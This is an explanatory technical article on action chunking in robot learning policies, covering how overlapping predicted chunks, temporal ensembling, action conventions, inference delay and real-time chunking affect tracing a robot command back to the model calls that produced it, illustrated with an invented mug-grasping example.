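# Attributing robot behaviour to individual actions within predicted action chunks

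## How does a predicted action chunk become robot motion?

Action chunking is a robot learning technique in which a control policy, the program that turns sensor readings into commands, predicts a short sequence of future actions at once. This sequence is called an action chunk. Typically, the robot carries out only the first part of a chunk before it takes a new camera image and the policy predicts again. Successive chunks therefore overlap in time, and there may be several predictions for the same movement, each made from a different image.

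Overlap between chunks makes it harder to explain why a robot moved as it did. Attribution means assigning shares of responsibility for an output or outcome to whatever contributed to it, such as inputs, internal parts of a model, single actions or whole model calls (a model call is one run of the policy on one observation). With a chunked policy, the first step is to find which call a movement came from, its position in the chunk and how old the image behind it was. No study seems to focus on attribution across overlapping chunks. Work on chunked control and work on interpreting robot models each provide part of an answer, and the rest needs some derivation. The mug example below is an illustration with invented numbers.

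### A grasp in eight steps

Suppose a robot arm that accepts ten commands a second has to pick up a mug. Its open gripper starts 6 cm from the mug. The observation consists of the camera image, the instruction and the arm's joint readings. In one call, the model predicts eight actions from this observation. The first six move the gripper to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 cm along the line to the mug, and the last two close the fingers. The robot executes the first two actions, then calls the model again.

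The prediction horizon, H, is the number of actions in a chunk, here 8. The execution horizon, h, is the number of control steps for which the robot follows a chunk before switching to a new one, here 2. An action's position is its place in the chunk, counted from 0. The notation a[τ|t] means the action for time τ predicted from the observation at time t, so its position is τ − t. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) indexes chunks the same way. *NestDex* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts the chunk at t + 1 instead, so its positions are shifted by one step relative to those used here.

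The table shows what each call predicts for times 0 to 7 if somebody nudges the mug 1 cm further away just after the first image. The robot executes the entries in bold. The later chunks extend past time 7, where the table ends.

| Call at | τ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | **1 cm** | **2 cm** | 3 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm | close | close |
| t = 2 | | | **3 cm** | **4 cm** | 5 cm | 6 cm | 7 cm | close |
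| t = 4 | | | | | **5 cm** | **6 cm** | 7 cm | close |
| t = 6 | | | | | | | **7 cm** | **close** |

The command that closes the gripper is a[7|6], at position 1 of the fourth chunk. The first call had placed the grasp at time 6, when the fingers would have closed short of the mug, but the robot never executed that action, a[6|0], because it was in the discarded part of its chunk. All four calls produced an action for time 7, so they form the covering set for that time, and their four actions are its candidates. In this example, the robot executes the candidate from the newest chunk. Some systems average the candidates instead, which is called temporal ensembling.

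The table also leaves out the time a model call takes. A call can easily last longer than a control step, and many systems compute the next chunk while the arm is still moving, which shifts the whole timeline.

### Where the scheme comes from

Control engineers worked like this long before robots learned from demonstrations. In receding-horizon control, a controller uses a mathematical model of the machine to plan several steps ahead, applies only the first few, measures the result and plans again. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) cites a 1988 paper by Mayne and Michalska for the idea. Learned chunking keeps this schedule but usually replaces the explicit planning with a neural network that imitates human demonstrations and outputs the sequence directly. This makes attribution harder, because researchers can no longer check a written cost function to see why one sequence ranked above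 another and have to look inside the network or experiment on it instead.

The term "chunk" comes from psychology and neuroscience, where it describes individual actions that the brain groups and executes as a unit. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar et al., 2023) brought it into robot imitation learning with a method called Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). The ACT policy takes four camera images and the joint positions of two arms, and outputs target positions for 14 joints at each of the next k time steps, with 50 steps per second. In the basic version, the robot executes all k steps before the policy receives new observations.

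Diffusion Policy, published the same year, has separate horizons for observation (how many recent observations go in), prediction and execution, with the execution horizon shorter than the prediction horizon. The execution horizon is also easier to change. Li and colleagues varied it at deployment without changing the policy, but fine-tuned the model again to vary the prediction horizon.

Today, chunks are used mainly in vision-language-action models, which adapt a network pretrained on images and text to output robot actions. Most of these models predict chunks, according to *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026). One good example is Physical Intelligence's π0.7, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). A backbone of about 4 billion parameters processes images, text and the robot's state. A smaller network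 of 860 million parameters, the action expert, reads the backbone's internal representations and produces 50 actions. The robot executes 15 or 25 of them and discards the rest. Most of the robots in that work run at 50 steps a second, so for them a chunk covers one second.

The share of predicted actions that are discarded varies widely. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach an action network to a 552-billion-parameter backbone, predict 16 actions on the simulated tabletop benchmark LIBERO and execute eight. *Flex-π* (2026) uses chunks of 32 actions on the same benchmark and replans every ten steps. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) execute all 24 actions of each chunk in their tests of large models, so every command has exactly one candidate action.

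The observation at time t can also include earlier images. π0.7 accepts up to six history frames per camera, sampled one second apart, so the actions predicted by a call at time t may depend on something that happened seconds earlier. Tracing a command to its call therefore narrows down which image influenced it but doesn't identify the exact one.

### How one call fills all the positions

In regression, the network outputs the whole chunk in a single pass. Training penalises the difference between the output and the demonstrated chunk, using the squared difference in most versions and the absolute difference in ACT. With a squared penalty, the best possible output is the average of the chunks demonstrated in that situation, and Yi and colleagues point out that this average need not be an action anyone demonstrated. If half the demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the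 right, a robot following the average would drive into it. A plain regression policy is deterministic, meaning that the same observation always gives the same chunk. This helps attribution because any change in the output comes from a change somebody made.

Flow matching starts from random noise and turns it into a chunk over several steps. During training, the method takes a demonstrated chunk A and a noise array ε of the same shape, picks a flow time s between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

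x_s = (1 − s)·ε + s·A

The network takes x_s, s and the observation as input and learns to predict the velocity A − ε, which points from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a chunk, the policy draws fresh noise and takes N small steps, each adding 1/N of the predicted velocity. ScaleVLA uses four steps and π0.7 uses five. If the noise at one position is −1 and the only sensible value there is 1, the velocity is 2, and four steps take the number through −0.5, 0 and 0.5 to 1. Each step updates all positions at once. Flow time is unrelated to control time, and the intermediate values never reach the robot. Diffusion policies are similar, but their network predicts the noise and the sampler removes it gradually.

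Because the starting noise is random, two calls on an identical observation can return different chunks, for example one that passes the obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right. This variety is much of the method's appeal. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Yi and colleagues measured 52.7% success for flow against 38.8% for regression. The noise is therefore also one of the causes of an action. Comparing two inputs requires holding the noise fixed or averaging over many draws, because otherwise a difference due to chance will look like an effect of the input.

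In either method, one model call produces the actions at all positions. The model receives no new observations between positions 2 and 3, so the action at position 3 can't respond to what happened after position 2. How the actions in a chunk depend on each other varies with the architecture. In π0.7, the 50 action tokens, one for each step, attend to each other in both directions, so noise at the end of the chunk can influence the first action. In the transformer version of Diffusion Policy, each action attends only to itself and earlier actions.

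Yi and colleagues show that weak coupling can hurt performance. They divided each action coordinate into 512 bins and had one model choose every bin separately in a single pass. Separate choices can each be reasonable and still not fit together. That model reached 27.1% on RoboCasa, while one that revised the same kind of bins over several rounds, with the current draft as input each time, reached 53.9%. Sharpening the single-pass model's choices with classifier-free guidance brought it to 49.2%, so the bins themselves did not cause the low score.

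Some vision-language-action models generate the chunk as a sequence of tokens, as a language model generates text. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) lists this as a common action interface, along with regression and flow matching. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that FAST, the best-known tokenizer, first compresses the chunk with a discrete cosine transform. Each number this transform produces describes a wave that spans the entire chunk, so explaining one token does not explain a single moment of the movement.

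### What the numbers mean to the arm

A chunk is an array of numbers whose meaning depends on how the actions are defined. An absolute action gives a target in a fixed frame, such as "go to 3 cm". A relative or delta action gives a change, which *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies as step-wise or chunk-wise. For the start of the mug approach, step-wise deltas are +1, +1, +1, each measured from the previous action, while chunk-wise deltas are +1, +2, +3, all measured from the pose at the start of the chunk. In three dimensions, with rotation included, *VLA Foundry* (2026) writes the chunk-wise version as T_rel = T_ref⁻¹ · T_t, where T_ref is the gripper's actual pose when the model makes its prediction and T_t is the target pose. Systems can also mix conventions. Flex-π, for example, expresses arm targets relative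 to the first state of the chunk but keeps gripper commands absolute.

The choice affects how errors spread. With step-wise deltas, the model's errors add up along the chunk. Feng and colleagues prove that the worst-case amplification is roughly (2H + 1)/π for a chunk of H actions, or about 5.4 for a chunk of eight, whereas absolute and chunk-wise actions do not amplify them. The arm's slips can also accumulate. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* notes that if the controller adds each delta to the arm's actual position, one slip displaces every later target, while an absolute target corrects the slip at the next step.

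Studies disagree about which convention works best. ACT did worse with delta joint positions than with absolute ones. Feng and colleagues found the reverse across more than 13,000 real-robot trials. On one arm, a regression policy that controlled gripper poses averaged a progress score of 69.0 with absolute actions and 89.6 with deltas. The kind of delta may explain part of the conflict, since their chunk-wise version outperformed the step-wise one by about 10% on average.

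The convention determines what can be attributed to a single output. Under absolute actions, the target at position 5 is one output of the model. Under step-wise deltas, it is the sum of six outputs, so attributing only the output at position 5 leaves out the other five. Under chunk-wise deltas, the measured starting pose is added to every target outside the network, so a faulty joint sensor can displace the whole chunk even if the network's output stays the same. Candidates also need converting to a common reference before comparison. If the arm lags and is at 1.8 cm at time 2, a[2|0] is +3 and a[2|2] is +1.2, but both mean a target of 3 cm.

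Each command still goes through further steps before the robot moves. π0.7's outputs go to a simple feedback controller that drives the joints towards their targets. When the model commands gripper poses, a numerical solver first converts them into joint angles (inverse kinematics). Feng and colleagues warn that such solvers become unreliable near certain arm configurations. In the real-world experiments with Diffusion Policy, the model issued ten commands a second and the system interpolated them to 125 a second.

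ACT relies on the difference between commanded and actual positions. Its training data came from people who moved a small leader arm by hand while a larger follower arm copied it. The recorded actions are the leader's joint positions, because the difference between the leader's and follower's positions determines how much force the follower applies. Similarly, a gripper commanded to close to less than the width of the mug stops at the mug, and the remaining difference between the commanded and actual width produces grip force. A log of measured positions would miss that part of the command.

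### Explaining an action and crediting it

Several interpretability tools can help trace a command back into the model. An input gradient, the derivative of one output number with respect to each input value, can show which pixels or joint readings would change the action if they changed slightly. Attention weights are the proportions in which one token draws on others inside a transformer. They can show where information could have come from, but not whether it affected the result. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. It can show which learned features, perhaps "gripper near object", are active during a model call.

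Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied activation patching to two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model on a clean instruction and on a corrupted one, for instance with "left" swapped for "right". They then repeated the corrupted run with one internal activation copied from the clean run and measured how much the prediction error changed. A large change shows that this part of the network carries information the output depends on. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and an empty instruction, but much less to synonyms.

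Patching requires an extra run for each component, so the study also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects with fewer runs. The estimates closely matched the results of real interventions in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. Gradient results on an unfamiliar robot model therefore need to be checked against at least a few real interventions. Averaging activations across token positions is also risky. Wulff and Cangelosi cite work on five vision-language-action models in which it destroyed information needed to produce the actions.

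All of these tools are meant to identify what caused an action at a given position. For a[7|6], the command that closed the gripper, the causes might include the mug's outline in the image from time 6, the joint readings and the noise draw. Anyone who has logged the image, joint readings and noise draw can rerun the call as often as needed, changing one thing at a time.

What the action caused in the world is a separate question, one of credit. Whether closing the fingers at time 7 lifted the mug depends on friction, on how earlier network calls steered the approach, and on whether the next call would have closed the gripper a moment later anyway. Answering this requires a simulator or repeated trials in which the robot does something else at time 7; rerunning the network is not enough.

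We can know what caused an action without knowing whether it affected the outcome. An action may depend heavily on the image but make no difference to the outcome, because the next chunk would have compensated for its absence. Another action may come almost entirely from the noise draw and still knock the mug over. We can trace in full the causes of a[6|0], the grasp that the first call scheduled too early, but in a system that drops old chunks it had no effect on the mug.

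## Which model calls produced a given command?

If the mug robot averaged its candidates instead of dropping old chunks, a[6|0] would affect the command at time 6. One of the four candidates for that time is "close", so the fingers would close about a quarter of the way while the gripper was still approaching. To find out which calls produced a command, we need to know which chunks cover its time step and how the software turns several candidates into one command.

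### Counting the candidates

Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, gives a formula for the covering set of a control time. In the notation used here, it is:

C(τ) = {t : the policy ran on the observation from time t, and 0 ≤ τ − t ≤ H − 1}

Suppose the policy runs every h steps and r steps have passed since the latest call. The candidates then sit at positions r, r + h, r + 2h and so on, up to H − 1, so their number is

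|C(τ)| = ⌊(H − 1 − r)/h⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This always comes to H/h, rounded either down or up. The mug robot, with H = 8 and h = 2, has four candidates for every command once it is under way. With h = 3 it would have three, three and two in turn. The first few commands of an episode have fewer, because there are no earlier calls to draw on.

In Jiang's main experiments, a chunk has 16 actions, but the first is for a moment that has already passed, which leaves 15. The policy runs every two steps, so commands alternate between eight and seven candidates. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a predecessor of π0.7 that also predicts 50 actions. On robots that run at 50 steps a second, it executes 25 of them, so each command has two candidates. On slower arms it executes 16, which gives four candidates for the first two steps after each call and three for the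 rest. ACT with temporal ensembling runs the policy at every step. With 100 actions per chunk, the best length in a test by Zhao and colleagues, each command has 100 candidates, the oldest predicted from an image about two seconds old.

The formula works only if h stays the same. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) presents a method that picks a new execution horizon for each chunk, so we have to read the covering set from the actual call times. Software can also empty the set. Zhao and colleagues' NestDex clears all stored predictions when a human operator runs a robot hand's learned motion backwards while recording demonstrations. Calls from before the reversal may still cover the current time according to their call times, but they no longer contribute to the command.

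### When one call supplies the command

Under plain receding-horizon control, every command comes from the newest chunk. The model call that produced the command at time τ took place at time h·⌊τ/h⌋, and the action's position in the chunk is r. Only actions at positions 0 to h − 1 reach the robot.

Li and colleagues had a policy that hardly moved at the start of each chunk. When they replanned often, the robot kept executing those slow first actions, because each new image looked much like the last one and led to another slow start. The policy performed best when the robot executed 15 actions from each chunk. It would be correct to trace each stalled command to the newest model call, but the replanning schedule caused the stalling as much as the model did.

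A call can also supply a command that the robot would have received without it. The call at time 6 supplied the mug robot's last two commands, "7 cm" and "close", but the chunk from time 4 contained the same two actions for those times. If the call at time 6 had failed and the robot had carried on with the older chunk, it would have received the same commands. We can know this only if somebody kept the discarded part of the older chunk.

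### When several calls share it

Temporal ensembling spreads the command over the whole covering set. In ACT, Zhao and colleagues compute a weighted average of the candidates a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on:

command = Σ wᵢ·aᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−m·i)

The index i starts at 0 for the oldest candidate. With a positive m, the oldest candidate has the largest weight and the newest has the smallest, even though the newest comes from the most recent image. A smaller m makes the weights more equal, which is why the ACT paper associates a smaller m with faster incorporation of new observations. At m = 0, all candidates have the same weight.

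Later papers don't all keep this order. *BAKU* (Haldar, Peng and Pinto, 2024), a policy for many household tasks, and NestDex (Zhao and colleagues) repeat ACT's convention. Jiang presents the ACT average with the same exponential but counts age from the newest call, which reverses the preference. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) weights the candidates by powers of a number η between 0 and 1, so the newest, with the lowest power, gets the largest weight. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) also counts back from the newest, but its weights are set by hand, so we can't tell from the index alone which candidates get the most weight.

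The effect of reversing the order depends on m and the number of candidates. With m = 0.01 and eight candidates, the largest weight is only 7% above the smallest. Jiang found the same success rate, 60%, for equal and exponential weights in a test with deliberately corrupted camera images. With 100 candidates, however, ACT's order gives the oldest candidate 2.7 times the weight of the newest, and reversing it gives the newest the larger weight by the same ratio.

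### One command, three answers

Suppose four calls have predicted a sideways movement in centimetres. The first two predicted 0, the third 0.2, and the newest, the first made with an obstacle in view, 1.0. The table follows from these invented numbers with ACT's order and m = 0.01, and the command comes to about 0.296 cm.

| Candidate, oldest first | Weight | Amount supplied | Share of command | Command without it |
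|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.4% | 0 | 0% | 0.397 |
| 0 | 25.1% | 0 | 0% | 0.395 |
| 0.2 | 24.9% | 0.050 | 17% | 0.328 |
| 1.0 | 24.6% | 0.246 | 83% | 0.066 |

The newest call has the smallest weight, yet it supplies most of the command. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions.

The weight, 24.6%, measures how sensitive the command is to this candidate. If the newest prediction had been 0.1 cm larger, the command would have been 0.0246 cm larger. We can calculate the weight before we know any of the predictions, so it gives no information about what the call predicted.

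The newest call contributed 0.246 of the 0.296 cm, or 83%, but this share depends on where zero is. If we measure the same targets from a point 1 cm further away, the candidates become 1, 1, 1.2 and 2, the command becomes 1.296, and the newest call's share drops to 38%, although the robot moves to the same place. Such shares make sense for relative actions, where zero means "stay put", but for absolute joint angles, the zero point usually depends on how somebody calibrated the arm.

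The last column shows what the command would have been without a call. Leaving out the newest candidate and rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 lowers the command by 0.230 cm. Moving the zero point doesn't change this difference. In general, removing a candidate a with normalised weight w lowers the command c by

w/(1 − w) · (a − c)

so a candidate matters more the further it is from the average. The two oldest calls supplied 0% of the command, but without either of them the robot would have moved about 0.1 cm further. They held the command back, which the breakdown into shares can't show.

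For the newest call, the removal figure is a reasonable estimate of what would have happened to this one command if the call had failed. It is less reasonable for older calls, because the table holds the later calls' predictions fixed. An older call also helped set earlier commands, so without it the arm would have been somewhere else and the later calls would have seen different images.

Hirota and colleagues faced a related problem when training policies by trial and error. After a command turns out well, their method has to make the predictions behind it more likely, so it divides the update among the calls in proportion to their weights. They note that this is an approximation, because the weighted sum of the calls' log-probabilities is not the log-probability of the averaged command. Many different sets of candidates can produce the same average. With unequal weights, the training signal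 is biased.

The weights don't always match each call's share of the final command either. The NestDex policy represents hand movements in a compressed code. Zhao and colleagues average the candidates in this code, and a neural network then expands the average into target positions for the hand's joints. Since that network isn't linear, a call with 24.6% of the weight need not account for 24.6% of any joint's target. We can still leave the call out of the average and run the network again to see how the targets change.

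### Formulas in a paper and weights on a robot

The software a robot runs may use different weights from the paper it cites. For example, an earlier version of the ACT code in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot learning library, updated a running average each time a new prediction arrived, keeping 99% of the old value and adding 1% of the new one. The documentation wrongly described this as equivalent to ACT's formula with m = 0.01. In the example above, the oldest candidate would get 97% of the weight and the command would be 0.012 cm instead of 0.296 cm. A later change, reproduced in D-Robotics' *Fix ACT temporal ensembling (#319)*, introduced the correct weights. According to its notes, a positive coefficient favours older actions and a negative one favours newer actions. Ensembling is off by default.

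LeRobot can also compute new chunks while the robot is moving, and it blends actions differently in this mode. Palma and Aractingi, in *Add Async Inference (#1196)*, offer four rules for combining a waiting action with a new prediction for the same time. The reference page *async inference* lists "weighted average" as the default, which takes 30% of the old value and 70% of the new one. The other three rules take half of each, 70% of the old and 30% of the new, or only the new.

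These rules combine two values at a time, so when a third prediction arrives, the "old" value is already a blend of the first two. After four predictions, the 30/70 rule gives them weights of 2.7%, 6.3%, 21% and 70%, oldest first, and our example command becomes 0.742 cm. The half-and-half rule, labelled an average in the software, gives them unequal weights of 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%. The same four predictions can therefore lead to commands from 0.012 to 1.0 cm, depending on the software version and one setting.

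### Why a command is not yet a motion

A command is usually a target, and the arm needs time to reach it. Consider a simple model in which the arm closes half the gap to its current target at each step. If c[τ] is the command and y[τ] the position the arm reaches, then

y[τ] = 0.5·c[τ] + 0.5·y[τ − 1] = 0.5·c[τ] + 0.25·c[τ − 1] + 0.125·c[τ − 2] + …

The current command has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25 and the one before that 0.125. Right after a switch to a new chunk, half of the arm's position still reflects commands from older chunks. With h = 2, the new chunk's share rises to 75% at the next step, and then the robot switches to the following chunk.

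If the mug robot lagged like this, it would be at about 6.0 cm at time 6, when its target was 7 cm. Measured from the starting point, 3.5 cm of that distance would come from the call at time 6, 2.1 cm from the call at time 4 and 0.4 cm from the two earlier calls. One step later, with the target still at 7 cm, the gripper would be at 6.5 cm, and the fingers would start to close half a centimetre short of the target. Someone watching might conclude that the model had misjudged the distance, even though its last targets were right.

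Ensembling reduces the newest call's influence on the arm's position, and lag reduces it further. In the four-candidate example, the newest call has 24.6% of the weight in the current command and none in earlier ones, so with this arm it would have about 12% of the weight in the position the arm reaches at that step.

Real arms don't follow such a simple rule. Haldar and colleagues run their policy at 10 Hz, and a separate controller smooths the motion between commands at 100 Hz. ACT sends its targets to controllers inside the motors. Finding the weights for a particular arm requires measuring how it responds, for example by commanding a small sudden change and recording the movement. A stiff arm that closes 90% of the gap at each step would give the latest command a weight of 0.9, and lag would hardly affect the attribution.

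### Which systems average and which discard

Temporal ensembling is still used in systems that build on ACT's approach. BAKU averages overlapping chunks, which Haldar and colleagues found important for smooth, precise motion. The two-armed system in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) and NestDex (August 2026) also average overlapping chunks.

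Large vision-language-action models, such as π0.7, more often discard a chunk's remaining actions than average them with those from later chunks. Black and colleagues tried such averaging, called temporal ensembling, early in their work on π0 but found that it hurt performance, so they execute actions from one chunk at a time. They give no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that π0 starts each prediction from random noise, so successive calls may predict different routes round an obstacle, and averaging them would give a command that neither call predicted. Speed may also matter. ACT needs about 10 milliseconds per call, which fits into its 20-millisecond control step, but π0 takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, so it couldn't produce a new chunk for every step at the same rate.

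In *When to Switch* (2026), policies on real robots predict twice as many actions as they execute. In simulation, predicting 40 actions and executing 20 worked better than predicting only 20. The paper suggests this is probably because errors grow towards the end of a chunk. If so, the oldest candidates, which ACT's weights favour, would tend to be the least accurate.

The model alone doesn't determine which method a robot uses. In its *Async Inference* tutorial, the robot maker Trossen Robotics runs models from the π family through LeRobot with the "weighted average" setting. With 50 actions per chunk and a new request when half of them are left, many commands would blend the outputs of two calls. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the π0 paper that each command on these robots came from a single call. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes another option, real-time chunking,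 which steers each new chunk towards the previous one, so a discarded candidate can also influence commands indirectly.

### What to log

To trace a command afterwards, we need the following record.

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Call number | Linking each command to its calls, even if their timing was irregular |
| Observation time | Finding the images and sensor readings the model received |
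| Noise seed | Reproducing the same chunk in a rerun |
| Full chunk | Comparing all candidates, including the discarded ones |
| Position | Matching each action to its control time |
| Weights | Knowing how much each candidate counted |
| Command | Checking the result of the blending |
| Measured state | Separating the model's choices from the arm's lag |

The log has to record each full chunk before any blending. LeRobot's ACT code keeps only the running average and a count of the predictions in it, so the individual candidates are gone by the time the robot moves. The logged weights should be the ones the software used, including zeros for candidates it dropped. A formula and a value for m are not enough, because the order often varies. The log also needs each candidate's position in its chunk, because systems differ in when their chunks start.

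The observation time should be the moment the camera captured the image, which can be earlier than the start of the call. Cameras can also capture images at different times, so a log needs one capture time per camera. Chef Robotics, in *Latency Aware Vision Language Action Models (VLAs) with System Identification*, prepares its models for these differences by shifting each camera's timestamps by a separate random amount during training.

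These records take little space compared with the images. An ACT chunk of 100 actions for 14 joints has 1,400 numbers. At 50 calls per second and four bytes per number, the chunks add up to 280 kilobytes per second, while ACT's four cameras produce about 184 megabytes of uncompressed images per second.

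## What changes when the next chunk is computed during motion?

So far, the mug robot has received each new chunk the moment it took an image, but real model calls take time. In Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), a call to a 3-billion-parameter model took 108 milliseconds on a stationary robot and 139 on a mobile one, including network transfer and image resizing. The company's earlier robots stood still during each call (synchronous execution). These pauses slow the robot and don't occur in the demonstrations the model learned from. A robot can instead keep following the old chunk while the model computes the next one (asynchronous execution).

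The inference delay, d, is the number of whole control steps between an observation and the arrival of the chunk predicted from it. At 50 commands a second, the two latencies above give d = 5 and d = 6.

### A timeline with a delay

Suppose a call lasts as long as two of the mug robot's steps, with H = 8 and h = 2 as before. The robot waits for its first chunk and then keeps moving.

| Time | Robot executes | Positions | Model computes |
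|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | chunk from image 0 | 0–1 | nothing |
| 2–3 | chunk from image 0 | 2–3 | chunk from image 2 |
| 4–5 | chunk from image 2 | 2–3 | chunk from image 4 |
| 6–7 | chunk from image 4 | 2–3 | chunk from image 6 |

The chunk from image 2 begins with actions for times 2 and 3, but it arrives at time 4, so the robot skips positions 0 and 1. The command that closes the gripper is now a[7|4] instead of a[7|6]. If somebody nudged the mug again just after time 4, image 6 would be the first to show it, and the chunk from that image would arrive at time 8, after the fingers had closed.

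A call at time t supplies the actions at positions d to d + h − 1. An action's position, τ − t, is also the age of the observation it was computed from. With d = 5 and h = 25 at 50 Hz, the ages run from 5 to 29 steps, or 100 to 580 milliseconds, with an average of 340 milliseconds. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) gives d + h as the worst case, which would be 30 steps here, but the next chunk takes over at exactly that step. A robot that pauses during computation works from images just as old in milliseconds, but its arm is still where the image showed it when the new chunk starts.

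The execution horizon h must satisfy d ≤ h ≤ H − d. If h were smaller than d, the next call would have to start before the last one finished, and if h were larger than H − d, the old chunk would run out before the new one arrived. With 50 actions per chunk and d = 5, h can be anything from 5 to 45.

A delay also changes which part of a chunk the robot executes. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example in which each chunk has 12 actions, the robot executes eight of them, and the delay is four steps. The robot therefore executes positions 4 to 11 instead of 0 to 7. Without the delay, it would have discarded positions 8 to 11.

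In practice, the delay varies from call to call. Astribot's *SmoothRL* (2026) points out that the start of the executed part depends on how long the current call takes and its end on how long the next call takes, so neither is known when the model generates the chunk. *SmoothRL* therefore makes fast calls wait until a fixed number of steps, n, has passed, so that the robot always executes positions n to 2n − 1. Other controllers estimate the delay. Motubrain's *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) describes what happens when a call takes longer than estimated: the controller enters the new chunk at a position that doesn't match where the arm is, and the arm jumps. Calls may also come at irregular intervals, as in the event-triggered scheme of *React When You Need To* (2026). The log described in the previous section therefore also needs the actual time of each handover.

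### How real-time chunking joins two chunks

Switching directly to the new chunk can jerk the arm. If the two chunks take different routes around an obstacle, the arm is already well along the old route when its next target jumps to the new one.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) deals with this by using the old chunk to guide how the new one is generated. The method, real-time chunking, works with diffusion and flow policies and needs no retraining. Some of the actions are already known, and the model generates the others to fit them, much like filling in the missing part of a photograph.

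When a call starts, the unexecuted actions in the old chunk overlap with the first H − h positions of the new one. The algorithm weights each position by how strongly the old action should guide the new one. For H = 50, h = 25 and d = 5, the positions divide as follows.

| Positions in new chunk | Old action for that time | Weight | What happens to the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | certain to run | 1 | already past on arrival |
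| 5–24 | available, but replaceable | 0.88 down to 0.001 | executed |
| 25–29 | none | 0 | executed |
| 30–49 | none | 0 | discarded |

The weight at position i in the middle region is

W_i = c_i · (e^(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1), with c_i = (H − h − i)/(H − h − d + 1)

It falls from 0.88 at position 5 to 0.43 at position 10 and 0.17 at position 15, because the old plan is less certain further ahead.

The guidance happens during denoising. At flow time s, the network takes the unfinished chunk x_s and outputs a velocity v. The algorithm uses it to estimate the finished chunk, Â = x_s + (1 − s)·v, and multiplies the difference between the old chunk and this estimate by the weights. Backpropagation then gives a correction g, the direction in which x_s has to change to reduce that difference, and the next step uses v + k·g as its velocity. The strength k is

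k = min(5, (s² + (1 − s)²)/(s(1 − s)))

With five denoising steps, k is 5, 4.25, 2.17, 2.17 and 4.25. Without the cap, k would be infinite at the first step. Black and colleagues found that high caps made the chunks diverge when there were few denoising steps.

Old actions can affect the new chunk in two ways that matter for attribution. First, an old action at position 3 can change the new action at position 27, even though the weight there is zero, because backpropagation runs through the whole network, which links the positions. Second, old actions in the middle region affect the new chunk even though the robot never executes them. The mug robot's premature grasp, a[6|0], had no effect as long as the robot dropped old chunks. With real-time chunking, it could bias the next chunk towards grasping too early.

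### How well it works

Black and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in Kinetix, a physics simulator, with chunks of eight actions. The tasks involve throwing, catching and balancing, and the policies control forces, so the robot can't hold its position while it waits. *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates on this benchmark, in per cent, from its own runs of 2,048 attempts for each combination of method and delay.

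| Method | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain switching | 75.1 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| Real-time chunking, first d actions only | 85.0 | 81.8 | 73.2 | 62.0 |
| Real-time chunking, with decaying weights | 89.3 | 84.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| Prefix conditioning learned in training | 88.5 | 86.0 | 80.0 | 72.1 |

The decaying weights add 4.3 points at a delay of one step and almost nothing at four. The formula predicts this because at d = 4 the execution horizon is also 4, so the middle region is empty and the two versions are the same algorithm.

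Black and colleagues tested π0.5 on two real robot arms with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They ran 480 episodes over 28 hours, with the normal delay of about six steps and with an extra 100 or 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking completed the most work per minute at every delay and did not slow down as the delay grew, while the pausing robot did. With the extra delays, temporal ensembling made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking was still faster after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the pausing robot's time, so continuous motion also seems to have prevented some mistakes.

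Other groups had less success with real-time chunking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* that it performed markedly worse on a Franka arm when they added delay. The guidance took 55 to 64 milliseconds per call, compared with 21 in the original tests, perhaps because they used ten denoising steps instead of five. The Motubrain team, working with a delay of eight steps (0.8 seconds), found that the guidance didn't make the start of the new chunk match the old one. On a conveyor-belt task, real-time chunking scored 30 out of 100 and a model trained to continue from old actions scored 96, though each score averages only five trials.

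We can't assume a new chunk continued the old one just because the software was running real-time chunking. If the log contains both full chunks, we can compare their actions for the d steps that were certain to run. A large difference means the guidance failed.

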